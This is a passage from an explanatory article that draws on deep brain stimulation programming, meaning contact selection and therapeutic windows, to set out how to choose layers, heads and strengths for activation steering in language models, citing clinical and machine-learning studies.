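For each contact, the clinician records the onset threshold, which is the lowest amplitude that gives a lasting benefit, and the ceiling, which is the lowest amplitude that causes unacceptable side effects. The therapeutic window is the range between them. The clinician lets the effect wear off before testing the next contact, then selects the one with the lowest onset threshold and the widest window for long-term stimulation.

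Both thresholds need to be measured because they vary so much between patients. In one study, the amplitude that relieved wrist rigidity ranged from 0.7 to 1.7 mA, and the amplitude that caused side effects ranged from 1.3 to 3.4 mA. These ranges overlap, so 1.5 mA could be too little for one patient and too much for another.

In *Electrophysiological signatures predict the therapeutic window of deep brain stimulation electrode contacts*, Rassoulou, Sharma and colleagues (2025) give an example with four contacts, tested up to 6 mA. If an effect never appeared, they recorded 6 mA for it.

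| Contact | Onset (mA) | Ceiling (mA) | Window (mA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | None found (6) | 5 |
| 3 | None found (6) | 4 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Contacts 1, 2 and 4 all start to help at 1 mA, but contact 2 is by far the best because it has the highest ceiling. Contact 3 has a negative window, meaning it caused side effects without any benefit.

Negative windows were common among the 45 patients whose reviews Rassoulou and colleagues used to train their prediction model. They attribute this to the many reviews done soon after surgery, when the relief from inserting the lead leaves less for the current to improve. Their hospital reviews the contacts five to seven days after surgery, to begin treatment, and again at 4–13 weeks. *Combining Multimodal Biomarkers to Guide Deep Brain Stimulation Programming in Parkinson Disease* (2022) tested patients about five months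 after surgery on average, so that most of the early relief had worn off. A contact may seem useless in the first week only because inserting the lead has already relieved the symptoms it would treat.

### Too many contacts to test

Directional leads make a full review much longer. A patient with two of them has 16 contacts, 12 of which are segments. Tinkhauser, Pogosyan and colleagues (2017) assume in *Directional local field potentials* that testing each contact takes about 20 minutes, so the segments alone would take about four hours. That would tire the patient and clinician and make the assessments less consistent.

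Even an ordinary review takes a lot of time. *Long-lasting concordance between imaging-guided and clinical-based STN-DBS programming* (Rigon, Bove and colleagues, 2026) describes a centre where the first session takes 50–70 minutes and patients return for another 11–14 programming visits over three years. In *Directional electrodes in deep brain stimulation* (2024), a survey by the European Association of Neurosurgical Societies, most experts said directional leads took them 20–50% longer to program than older ones.

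The common solution is to test whole rings before single segments. The clinician switches on all three segments at a level together, so that they act as a ring, and compares the levels. The clinician then tests single segments only at the level with the widest window. On a lead with four levels, this takes seven tests instead of ten, or four if the best level is one of the undivided rings at the ends. *Directional Deep Brain Stimulation Programming in Parkinson's Disease and Essential Tremor Patients* (2025) describes a centre where clinicians don't test single segments in the first session.

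Testing rings first can miss a good site. If a ring causes side effects because current reaches a sensitive structure on one side, its window will look narrow, even though a segment facing the other way might work well. Samanci mentions a proposal to try single segments wherever the ring's window is below 2 mA, which would help find such sites. The searchlight method instead starts from a segment that gives partial benefit without side effects, then moves the current up, down or around the lead. Nobody has compared these strategies directly, so the main argument for testing rings first is that it saves time.

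The size of the steps also matters, because some patients responded to single segments at only 0.3 mA, and a clinician who raises the current in steps of 0.5 mA would overshoot that level.

A shorter kind of review tests each contact at a single amplitude. In *Local Field Potential-Guided Contact Selection Using Chronically Implanted Sensing Devices* (2022), clinicians in Cologne tested ten contact settings per lead at 2 mA, in random order and without telling the patient which contact was active or how strong the current was. The random order and the blinding guard against fatigue and expectation. But this kind of test can only show which contact has the most effect at the chosen amplitude, and it cannot find the onset or the ceiling.

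### The layer sweep

A layer sweep is the neural network counterpart of testing electrode contacts one by one. For each candidate layer, the researcher computes a steering direction from the layer's activations, adds it there at a chosen strength, and has the model answer a fixed set of prompts. The researcher scores the answers for the target behaviour and for coherence, and compares them with unsteered answers to the same prompts. The researcher repeats this at several strengths to find the lowest one that produces the behaviour and the lowest one that reduces coherence.

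Testing five layers at ten strengths takes 50 runs, which a computer can finish without supervision, so there is little reason to test every layer at a single fixed strength, as clinicians sometimes do with electrode contacts.

However, strength has to be comparable across layers. The residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B grows with depth, so a vector of length 4 has a strength of about 0.5 at layer 8 but only 0.17 at layer 24. A sweep with a fixed vector length therefore pushes layer 8 about three times as hard as layer 24, and that alone may explain any difference between them.

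### The best layer varies between inputs

A sweep usually ends with the single layer that works best on average. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, measured how much is lost by using that layer for every input. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers) on 13 behaviours, including narcissism and willingness to accept a new goal, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions per behaviour.

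For each question, they steered with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the log probability of the wanted answer minus that of the other answer. The question's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to the seven results. With a slope of 1, raising the coefficient by 1 multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by about 2.7.

Choosing the best layer for each question, instead of using one layer for all, raised steerability by an average of 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen.

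Gadgil and colleagues also built a tiny artificial model that shows how this can happen. It has four possible inputs and two layers to steer, and it replaces negative numbers with zero between those layers. Part of a change at layer 1 can therefore be lost for one input but remain for another. The table gives the score for the wanted behaviour, where higher is better.

| Input | Unsteered | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
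|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

An ordinary sweep would select layer 2, which has the better average but gives worse results on inputs A and C than no steering. Using the better layer for each input would give an average of 3.5.

In practice, nobody can choose layers this way, because it requires testing every layer on every question and already knowing the wanted answer. The gains of 55% and 86% are therefore upper limits. To get some of the benefit without knowing the answers, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt. A separate model converts the prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the small network uses those numbers to pick a layer.

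With an ordinary difference-of-means vector, this predictor raised steerability by 19% in Llama (from 1.26 to 1.50) and by 12% in Qwen (from 1.49 to 1.68). The share of questions that moved in the wanted direction rose from 75% to 85% in Llama, but only from 83% to 85% in Qwen. The predictor can narrowly miss the best layer for a question and still help, since the second- and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer on average.

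The benefit was larger in Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 64 layers. Using the predictor instead of the fixed layer raised steerability from 0.23 to 0.99. A researcher who tried only the fixed layer might have concluded that this model hardly responds to steering.

Steerability is a limited guide to choosing a site because you can't read either threshold from a slope. A layer could have a steep slope and still produce damaged text at a modest strength. Gadgil and colleagues tested the fluency and coherence of longer answers and found no meaningful loss, but they did so only at a coefficient of 1.

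Much of the variation between inputs may also have a simple cause. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) steered three layers at a time in two 32-layer models, using yes/no questions about six traits. For each question, they tried all 4,960 sets of three layers to find the largest gain. They then trained a predictor similar to that of Gadgil and colleagues. On questions where the model was not already almost certain of the wanted answer, the predictor achieved 93% of the largest gain in Llama-3-8B and 66% in Aya-Expanse-8B.

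But a simpler scheme did at least as well in 19 of 24 comparisons. It used two fixed sets of layers, one for questions where the wanted answer was "yes" and one for "no", and a classifier to predict which applied. Finding those two sets took about 155 times as much computation as training the predictor. With equal computation, the simpler scheme still won every comparison on Aya but lost most of them on Llama.

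Each question's own best layers worked better than layers taken from another question with the same wanted answer, so the questions also differed in other ways. But most of the usable gain came from knowing which answer to aim for. A researcher may therefore get much of the benefit by sorting inputs into a few groups and running a sweep for each.

### Steering several layers at once

Sometimes a change at one layer fades before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rate how happy, sad or angry each one was. They took a steering direction for happiness from a probe and added it at layer 8. Probes detected the change at layer 8, but it disappeared within a few layers, and the model's ratings stayed the same. When they steered layers 7 to 14 together, the change reached the output.

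Bigelow and colleagues think that later layers corrected the intervention. The type of vector also mattered, because a difference-of-means vector did work at a single layer. This may be partly because later layers don't necessarily use a direction that is good for reading a concept. So before ruling out a layer that shows no effect in a sweep, it is worth checking whether the change faded on the way to the output, and trying another vector or a range of layers.

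Searching every combination of layers quickly becomes impractical, as it does with segmented leads. Nelwan and Wicaksono's results suggest a way to avoid this search. For each question, they ranked the layers by their separate effects and steered the top three together. Averaged over all test questions, the gain was within about 2.6 percentage points of that from the best possible set of layers in every comparison. The steering vectors at the effective middle layers point in similar directions, so one layer can often replace another.

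The shortcut is less reliable for choosing one set of layers to use on every question. The best fixed set of three consisted of the three best single layers in only 10 of 24 cases.

Steering more layers also increases the total strength, which can do harm. Nelwan and Wicaksono tested steering a fixed set of the layers with the largest average effects. Over 2,400 tests, steering one layer made 12 correct answers wrong, while steering five made 249 wrong. Steering five layers corrected 228 wrong answers, so it caused more errors than it fixed.

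Weaker steering at each layer avoided much of the damage. Steering four layers of Llama at full strength each lowered the probability of the wanted answer by 4 percentage points on average, while half strength raised it by 10. A researcher who compares one layer with four at the same strength per layer is therefore changing both the number of layers and the total steering strength.

There is also no general rule about how many layers to steer. When Gadgil and colleagues steered two predicted layers instead of one, steerability on the multiple-choice questions rose from 1.50 to 1.75 in Llama with the ordinary vector. It fell from 2.36 to 1.19 with vectors that a small network had learned to adapt to each input.

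For some inputs, steering may not work at any layer. Nelwan and Wicaksono had 206 test cases in which the model was strongly biased against the wanted answer, and in 155 of them, none of their methods for choosing layers changed the model's answer.

### An example with five layers

This example and its numbers are invented. A team wants a 32-layer model to agree less often with users' false claims. It tests five layers, raising the steering strength at each in steps of 0.02 times the length of the residual stream vector.

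Before starting, the team decides how large a fall in agreement would be worthwhile and how much harm it would accept. The onset threshold is the lowest strength that achieves the worthwhile fall, and the ceiling is the lowest strength that causes unacceptable harm. The last column shows what the team would have seen if it had tested every layer only at a strength of 0.20.

| Layer | Onset | Ceiling | Window | Result at 0.20 alone |
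|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 | Works |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 | Works |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | Works |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 | Harmful |
| 24 | None | – | – | No benefit |

Layer 16 has both the lowest onset and the widest window, so the team chooses it. Layer 12 is the reserve because its window is almost as wide. Layer 20 has a slightly lower onset than layer 12, but its window is only half as wide.

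Testing only at 0.20 would have been misleading. Layer 8 gives no benefit below that strength and causes harm at 0.22, but it would have looked as good as layer 16. Layer 20 works from 0.10 up to its ceiling of 0.16, but it would have looked unusable. Testing only at 0.12 would have reversed both verdicts, with layer 20 working and layer 8 showing no benefit. Neither test would have shown that layer 16 works at 0.08.

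Large steps cause a similar problem. With steps of 0.05, the team would have recorded a range of 0.15–0.25 for layer 12 and 0.10–0.20 for layer 20. Both windows would appear 0.10 wide, even though one is twice as wide as the other.

### A standard for testing sites

The evidence supports testing several sites at several strengths, recording both thresholds for each site, keeping a reserve site, and reporting how much the results vary between inputs. These practices are inferred from clinical practice and the steering experiments, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

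The sweep can start with widely spaced layers and then cover the neighbours of the best ones, much as clinicians test rings before segments. Its steps should be small enough to separate the leading candidates. The Cologne clinicians did not tell the patient which contact or amplitude was in use. A sweep should similarly hide the layer and strength behind each answer from the scorer, whether that is a person or another model.

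Clinicians use other contacts as backups. If stimulation causes persistent tingling, for instance, they may switch to a higher contact that also relieves the symptoms. A steering team can do the same only if it has measured the thresholds of a second layer. That layer should probably not be right next to the first, because vectors at nearby layers can be so similar that both sites might fail for the same reason.

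The team should report the average effect, the share of inputs that moved in the wrong direction, and how far the best layer for individual inputs lies from the chosen one. It should also break the results down by the answer it was steering toward. If one group of inputs does much worse than the rest, the team should run a separate sweep for that group before accepting a single layer for all inputs.

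## Choosing sites from recordings, maps and probes

Testing every contact on two directional leads can take hours, and testing every neuron in a language model one at a time is infeasible. Clinicians and steering researchers have looked for quicker measurements that identify good sites in advance. Clinicians can use a recording of the brain's electrical activity or a map of where the lead lies, while steering researchers usually use a probe or a gradient.

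Such a measurement could replace test stimulation or just shorten the list of sites to test, which is much easier. A measurement that identifies the best contact only half the time is a poor substitute for testing, but it can still save time if it rarely excludes a good contact.

### Beta activity

DBS contacts can record as well as stimulate. In Parkinson's disease, neurons in the STN produce unusually strong rhythmic activity in the beta band, between 13 and 35 Hz. The strength of this activity, called beta power, rises with slowness and rigidity, and both levodopa and stimulation reduce it. The contact that records the most beta power might therefore be the best one to stimulate.

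Behnke, Peach and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Stability of Spatial Distribution and Peak Dynamics of Subthalamic Beta Power*, checked this in 33 patients, following some for up to 44 months. Each recording lasted about 20 seconds, with the patient off medication and the stimulator off. The contact with the most beta power was in clinical use in 45% of hemispheres at 3 months, 53% at 12 months and 50% at 18 months or later.

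About a third of all contacts were in use at each visit (138 of 408 at 3 months), so a contact picked at random would have matched the clinicians' choice about a third of the time. Beta power is therefore informative, but selecting by beta power alone gives a different contact from the clinicians' choice in about half of hemispheres.

*Identifying maximal beta power from directional subthalamic local field potentials* (Behnke, Peach and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found a smaller advantage over chance. A year after surgery, the segment with the strongest beta power was in use in 62.5% of 56 hemispheres, compared with 48.8% expected by chance. Chance was so high because clinicians usually stimulated all three segments of a ring together, so any segment on that level counted as a match. Some patients took part in both studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

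Part of the difficulty is that the implanted device measures the voltage difference between two contacts, so researchers have to estimate the activity at each contact from several pairs. Behnke and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, and only one beat chance at finding a segment in clinical use. They also had more direct recordings from 28 hemispheres, made through external wires soon after surgery. The same method identified the strongest segment in 54% of these. They conclude that the estimates offer "probabilistic guidance".

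Repeating the recording helps in choosing a level. One 20-second recording identified the strongest pair of neighbouring levels about 80% of the time, and three recordings raised this to about 95%. For segments, even nine recordings reached only about 80%.

Recordings made just after surgery are less useful because inserting the lead temporarily suppresses beta activity. In the 2025 study, beta power in the first days averaged 13% of its value at 3 months. Between those two recordings, the strongest beta power shifted to a different level of the lead in 30% of hemispheres, compared with 20% between 3 and 12 months.

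This may partly explain a weaker result from Düsseldorf. *Subthalamic beta peak power ratio as an electrophysiological marker* (Molinari, Sure and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 27 patients one to three days after surgery. The height of the beta peak did not predict which contact was used long term or the size of the therapeutic window. But for peaks between 12 and 20 Hz, the ratio of a contact's peak power on medication to its peak power off medication explained 23.7% of the variation in the therapeutic window.

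Windows were wider where medication had reduced the peak less, which is surprising because one might expect the best site to be where an effective drug has the most effect. The ratio also did not predict which contact clinicians used, so the result needs replication before anyone uses the ratio to choose a contact.

### Evoked responses

A contact can also record how the tissue responds to stimulation. A pulse in or near the STN produces an oscillation of a few hundred hertz that fades within tens of milliseconds. Researchers call this evoked resonant neural activity. A clinician can stimulate through one contact, record from the others, and look for where the response is strongest.

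Recording evoked responses is closer to test stimulation than recording at rest, because it measures a reaction to current. But that reaction is a voltage, which does not show whether the patient's wrist has loosened or their speech has become slurred. Clinicians therefore need to check evoked responses against clinical effects, as they must with beta power.

### Why clinical use is an imperfect yardstick

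Most of these comparisons treat the clinicians' choice of contact as correct, but it may not be. Behnke and colleagues point out that clinicians may not have tested some unused contacts consistently. Clinicians may also have rejected a contact with high beta power because it caused side effects or did not control tremor.

Molinari and colleagues describe similar problems with monopolar review. The clinician has to choose one contact even when several have wide therapeutic windows, and cannot take delayed effects into account.

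When a recommendation based on a recording is compared with the clinician's choice, it counts as a mistake if the clinician chose a different contact that works equally well. A recommendation can also count as correct because the clinician chose the same mediocre contact. Finding out whether a recommendation is good requires stimulating at the recommended contact and measuring the patient's symptoms. Behnke and colleagues cite one small study that did this and found beta-guided programming no worse than ordinary programming in the short term.

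### Maps of the stimulated tissue

To build a map, software first aligns brain scans from before and after surgery to show where each of the lead's contacts lies in the patient's anatomy. It then calculates the electric field for a given setting and marks the volume of tissue activated, which is the region where the field is strong enough to activate nerve fibres.

The volume is a simplification. Roediger, Dembek and colleagues (2022) explain in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming based on electrode location* that the usual model treats activation as all or nothing. But activation depends on the thickness of the fibres and their angle to the field, which nobody knows for an individual patient.

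To find out which tissue is worth activating, researchers combine results from many patients. They map each patient's volume onto a standard template brain and identify the points associated with the greatest improvement, a region called the sweet spot. For Parkinson's disease, most studies place it in or near the upper rear part of the STN.

Connectivity-based targeting defines a site by its connections. Researchers use diffusion MRI, which measures the movement of water along nerve fibres, to estimate which pathways pass through the stimulated volume. They then look for pathways whose stimulation is associated with improvement. In principle, two patients could receive the same treatment at slightly different coordinates if the relevant fibres run differently in their brains.

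### A trial of automatic programming

Roediger and colleagues tested whether a map alone was enough to choose the settings. Their program, StimFit, was trained on more than 600 settings from 50 earlier patients. For a new patient, it simulates 200 simple settings on each lead, then adjusts the most promising one in small steps to maximize the predicted relief of slowness and rigidity. It rejects any setting whose predicted risk of side effects is above a chosen limit, usually 20% in the trial.

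The trial included 35 patients in Berlin who already had settings from ordinary programming. Researchers tested each patient on those settings and on StimFit's on the same day, in random order, about 45 minutes after switching each set on. Neither the patient nor the examiner knew which settings were in use. The researchers decided in advance to count StimFit as non-inferior if they could rule out a disadvantage of 5 points or more on the revised UPDRS-III.

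| Measure | Ordinary programming | StimFit |
|---|---|---|
| Total score (47.3 without stimulation) | 24.7 | 26.3 |
| Improvement in slowness and rigidity | 46% | 43% |
| Improvement in tremor | 70% | 62% |
| Improvement in axial symptoms | 36% | 35% |
| Patients' satisfaction (0–100) | 74 | 55 |

StimFit met the target, averaging 1.6 points worse than the ordinary settings (95% confidence interval, 4.0 points worse to 0.9 points better). Computing its settings took less than three hours per patient, while the ordinary settings came from an average of 28 days of DBS-related treatment since surgery.

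The difference between the two scores varied considerably from patient to patient, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. If the differences followed a normal distribution, about a third of patients scored more than 5 points worse with StimFit, and about a sixth scored more than 5 points better. Some of this spread must come from the imprecision of a single examination.

Patients also clearly preferred their ordinary settings. The main reason seems to have been tremor, which the researchers, to keep the trial simple, had left out of StimFit's goal. Once they adjusted for tremor, the difference in satisfaction disappeared. A program that chooses a site for one symptom can therefore do well on the total score and still leave patients dissatisfied.

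Six of the 35 patients had immediate side effects from the StimFit settings, such as muscle contractions, slurred speech or vertigo. The researchers lowered the amplitude by an average of 0.41 mA to stop the side effects. The trial therefore supports using StimFit to find starting settings rather than final ones.

### Small differences in the target

Brandt, Stopic and colleagues (2024), in *A Retrospective Comparison of Multiple Approaches to Anatomically Informed Contact Selection*, looked at longer-term results in 28 patients in Cologne. They compared five ways of choosing a contact:

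- monopolar review
- a visual choice that lined up the top of the activated volume with the top of the STN
- a visual choice that placed 10–25% of the volume above the STN
- a program that covered as much as possible of the part of the STN involved in movement
- a program that covered as much as possible of the group's own published sweet spot

The researchers measured how closely the volume from each of the four map-based methods matched the one in use after 12 months, and asked whether patients with a closer match had improved more. No patient received settings chosen by any of these methods. The measure of match was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two volumes, so two volumes of 100 mm³ each that share 60 mm³ score 0.6.

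Only the first visual method showed a significant relationship, with a correlation of 0.36. The relationship was no longer significant when the target was moved slightly higher. The program that aimed for the sweet spot showed no significant relationship either, even though the sweet spot came from earlier patients' results. Brandt and colleagues suspect that errors arise when software transfers a target from the template brain to an individual one.

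Monopolar review did not show a significant relationship either (its correlation was 0.19), which raises doubts about any standard that relies on testing. But with only 54 hemispheres, the gap between 0.19 and the visual method's 0.36 could easily be due to chance, so the study does not show that the visual method is better. The clinicians also tested benefit only at 2 mA, so the onset thresholds are unknown.

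Brandt and colleagues also cite a comparison of immediate effects, in which monopolar review controlled symptoms better than a visual choice in 92% of cases. Monopolar review may be better at finding what works on the day than at predicting what will work a year later. The Cologne group planned to test image-guided programming in prospective studies.

### Image-guided programming over one to three years

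*Sustained Therapeutic Benefits Using Image‐Guided Programming at Activation of Deep Brain Stimulation* (Aldred, Zesiewicz and colleagues, 2025) is a registry study of map-based settings in everyday practice. It followed 57 patients whose clinicians had chosen the first settings from images. Movement scores off medication improved by 55% at 6 months and 45% at one year. The first session took 39 minutes on average, not counting the time spent preparing the images.

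The study had no control group, and some of its authors worked for the manufacturer of the stimulator. Programming records at one year were available for only 21 patients. The choice of contacts and the division of current between them were unchanged in 22 of these patients' 42 leads at 6 months and in 18 at one year, so more than half of the initial choices had been revised within a year.

Aldred and colleagues also report that the stimulated volumes at the start and after a year overlapped by 92% on average. They divided the overlap by the smaller of the two volumes, which makes stimulation look more stable than it was. If the first volume lies entirely inside a second one twice as large, the overlap is still 100%.

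The best evidence for using maps to shorten the list comes from the three-year study by Rigon and colleagues. Clinicians programmed the patients' stimulators without seeing the reconstructed images. Two raters later used the images to mark the levels inside the STN, and these matched the levels in use on 52 of 67 leads (77.6%).

The images were better for excluding levels than for choosing them. Of the levels the raters had marked as suitable, 54% were in use, while 85% of those marked as unsuitable were not. The published figures imply that about two-thirds of all levels were unused, so the images raised the chance of a correct exclusion from about 67% to 85%. The figures also imply that a clinician who followed the images could have skipped slightly more than half of the levels.

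Skipping levels has a drawback, since 15% of the excluded levels were in use after three years. But patients whose level matched the images did no better than the others, so some of those exclusions may have done no harm.

Among patients with directional stimulation, those whose active segments faced the direction recommended from the images did improve more, by about 16 points on the UPDRS-III. This comparison included only 16 patients and the estimate is very imprecise, so it supports running a larger study more than it supports trusting the images on direction. The raters' exclusions were also less reliable for segments (72%) than for levels.

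### Where a probe reads a concept and where steering changes it

A probe is roughly the network equivalent of a brain recording. It shows how well a concept can be read at each layer. Researchers often steer at the layer where the probe is most accurate, assuming that the best place to read a concept is also the best place to change it.

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in three models that accept text, sound and images. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. They trained probes to recognise emotions from sounds and images, then tested them on text, where the probes did best at layer 27. They then steered the model towards joy with a vector 0.12 times as long as the activations at each steered layer. A separate classifier scored the model's text for joy from 0 to 1, and the table shows how much the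 score changed.

| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.13 | +0.02 |
| 18 | +0.15 | −0.004 to +0.31 | −0.07 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 | +0.39 to +0.69 | −0.10 |

Steering at the probe's best layer did no better than adding a random vector. Wang and colleagues emphasise that steering the four middle layers had an effect about 26 times as large. But they steered each of those four layers at full strength, so the two conditions differed in the total amount of steering as well as in depth.

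Layer 18 alone is a fairer comparison. Its effect was about seven times that of layer 27, but its interval just includes zero, and the ratio is unstable because layer 27's effect was only 0.02. A larger sweep, with 100 outputs per setting instead of 30, makes the difference more convincing. In that sweep, layer 18 gave +0.19, and the effects near both ends of the network were close to zero.

The best layers for probing and steering also differed in the other two models:

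| Model | Layers | Best layer for probe | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers | Joy effect, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 | +0.55 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 | +0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 | +0.02 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that steering works best in layers from about the middle of the network to three-quarters of the way through. But MiniCPM hardly responded to steering, so the position of its best layer means little, and the evidence for this pattern comes from only two models. The correlations also show that steering tended to work somewhat better at layers where the probe was more accurate, even though the best layer for steering was not the one where the probe was most accurate.

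One likely reason is that too few layers remain after a late change for it to have much effect. To examine this, the researchers converted the activations at each layer of Qwen into predictions of the next word. The word for the target emotion ranked low until layer 23, where it jumped close to the top. After that point, a probe can still detect the emotion, perhaps even more easily, but the next word is already largely determined.

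They expressed this as a formula in which steering needs both a readable concept and enough remaining layers:

effect at layer L ∝ max(0, probe accuracy at L − θ) × max(0, last layer − L − τ)

Here θ is the lowest useful probe accuracy and τ is the number of final layers where steering no longer works. At the last layer, the second factor is zero, so the predicted effect is zero however accurate the probe is. With θ and τ fitted to each model, the formula predicted the best steering layer exactly in Qwen, but missed by one layer in Phi-4 and by nine in MiniCPM. The fitting makes the two close predictions weaker evidence for the formula, but the formula does explain why choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone can select one that is too late.

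### Why gradients can miss the right neuron

Like probes, gradients can serve as a shortcut. A gradient estimates how much the output would change if a component's activation changed very slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every component. This makes gradients attractive for searching through neurons, since Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons but 32 layers.

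Liu found neurons that control behaviour even though their gradients are close to zero. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B switches the model from addition to multiplication when a researcher drives it hard enough, yet it ranked last by gradient among 61 neurons in a controlled comparison. Another neuron, in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B, switched the output from English to Chinese on 12 of 12 prompts but ranked in the bottom few percent by gradient.

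The reason is that a gradient describes only very small changes. If t is the size of the intervention, the change in the model's preference for the new answer is approximately

change ≈ p·t + ½·q·t²

where p is the gradient and q is the curvature, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the intervention grows. Take two invented neurons, A with p = 0.2 and q = 0, and B with p = 0 and q = 0.2. At t = 0.1, A changes the preference by 0.02 and B by only 0.001. At t = 4, A changes it by 0.8 and B by 1.6. A ranking by gradient would put A first and give B a score of zero, although B is the stronger controller at the strength that matters.

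Liu scanned 200 neurons and ranked them by curvature, but the highest-ranked ones in a Qwen model had no effect on its arithmetic. It worked better to compare activations on contrasting prompts, pick out the neurons that differed, and test those at several strengths.

Liu's result applies only to gradients calculated for the next token. Work on attention heads shows that gradients calculated over a whole answer can do much better.

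### Causal mediation of attention heads

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, looked for the attention heads that carry a difference between two prompts. Suppose that one prompt asks for an answer about time in prose and the other asks for it in verse. The researchers run the model on the prose prompt but replace the output of one head with its output from the verse prompt. They then calculate

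score = log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

for two answers that the model wrote earlier. A head with a high score makes the verse answer more likely although the prompt still asks for prose. After scoring every head, they steer the ones with the highest scores.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every head. Attribution patching estimates all the heads' scores from only two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the gradient at each head by the difference between that head's outputs in the two forward passes.

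The researchers compared these methods with probes, with random choice, and with "knockouts", which score a head by setting its output to zero. They used three models and three tasks: refusing requests, criticising a user's work more freely, and writing in verse. A steered answer counted as a success only if it received top marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency.

| How the heads were chosen | Average success |
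|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.40 |
| Probes | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.27 |
| Knockouts | 0.26 |

The gradient shortcut did as well as full patching, so Liu's finding is not a reason to reject gradients in general. Choosing heads by knockout did slightly worse than choosing them at random, probably because a behaviour can depend on a head that cannot produce it.

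Each average covers 120 combinations of strength and number of heads, including many that no one would use, so it measures how easy it is to find a working setting more than how good the best setting is. The ranking also varied, with probes beating patching on verse in two of the three models when the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with an average instead of adding a vector.

Steering randomly chosen heads sometimes worked surprisingly well. When the task was to criticise a user's work, steering a random 3% of heads in one model succeeded on every prompt at some strengths. A researcher who had tested only the heads chosen by patching might have credited patching for the success. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also found that steering all heads worked equally well for some models and tasks.

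The same task shows why the final test needs new prompts. When the researchers used a different set of sycophancy questions, success fell to between 10% and 30%. The original prompts differed only in whether the user said they loved or hated the work, so the chosen heads may have represented the user's opinion rather than the model's tendency to agree with it.

Doubts about choosing sites this way go back at least to 2023, when Peter Hase and colleagues studied fact editing in language models. Researchers had been locating the layers that seemed to store a fact and then changing the weights there. Hase and colleagues found that edits at other layers could work just as well, so locating a fact did not help them choose which layer to edit.

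### A standard for using indirect measurements

Researchers should use recordings, maps and probes to shorten the list of sites, then choose among the remaining sites by their measured effects. Like the earlier standards, this one is an untested inference.

The more candidate sites there are, the more of them need to be ruled out before testing. Testing 32 layers at ten strengths takes 320 runs, which is usually feasible, so there is little reason to exclude a layer based on a probe. Testing 459,000 neurons the same way would take about 4.6 million runs, so some screening is unavoidable.

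The most important property of a screening method is how often it excludes a good site. Rigon and colleagues could calculate this rate because clinicians had chosen contacts without seeing the images. A steering team can estimate it by testing a random sample of the sites that its probe or gradient ranked low. If any of these work as well as the shortlisted sites, the list is too short or the method is unsuitable.

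The sweep of the remaining sites should use prompts that weren't used to choose them. The team should also steer the same number of random sites, and add random vectors of the same length as the steering vector at the selected sites. If random sites work as well as the selected ones, the screening has added nothing, and if random vectors work as well as the steering vector, the team hasn't shown that the direction matters.

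## Setting the strength

Even at the best site, stimulation is useful only within a therapeutic window, which runs from the strength where it starts to have an effect (the onset threshold) to the strength where it starts to do harm (the ceiling). Clinicians have to find this window separately for each patient, and steering researchers have to find it for each model, vector and setting.

### Why no single amplitude suits every patient

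*Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders* cites a study of wrist rigidity in which benefit began at 0.7 to 1.7 mA and side effects at 1.3 to 3.4 mA, depending on the patient. An amplitude high enough to help every patient would therefore cause side effects in some. For example, if one patient benefits without side effects from 0.7 to 1.3 mA and another from 1.7 to 3.4 mA, no single amplitude suits both.

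*Neural pathway activation in the subthalamic region depends on stimulation polarity* suggests why a window exists. As the amplitude rises, the current activates more of the fibres that relieve symptoms, but also more of the fibres that carry movement commands from the cortex, which makes muscles contract. The window is the range of amplitudes that activate enough of the first group without activating too many of the second. Researchers widely agree on which fibres cause the contractions but still debate which ones relieve symptoms.

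The ceiling also depends on which side effects the patient and clinician will accept. *Role of Neurosurgical Interventions in the Treatment of Movement Disorders* describes tests during surgery in which rigidity disappeared at 0.94 V. Tingling began at 2 V, problems with eye movement at 3 V, and abnormal muscle contractions at 3.4 V. The window is about 1.1 V wide if tingling is unacceptable and about 2.1 V wide if the patient can tolerate it.

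Clinicians do not share one way of interpreting the therapeutic window. In *Perception of the Deep Brain Stimulation Therapeutic Window*, Gozman, Wong and Fanty (2025) surveyed programmers at the University of Florida. The amplitudes the programmers gave were higher at the top contact than at the bottom one, by about 30% for leads in the subthalamic nucleus (STN) and about 50% for leads in the globus pallidus internus. Gozman and colleagues describe their survey as a first step towards a universal standard, so no such standard existed after more than thirty years of practice.

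### What amplitude, frequency and pulse width do

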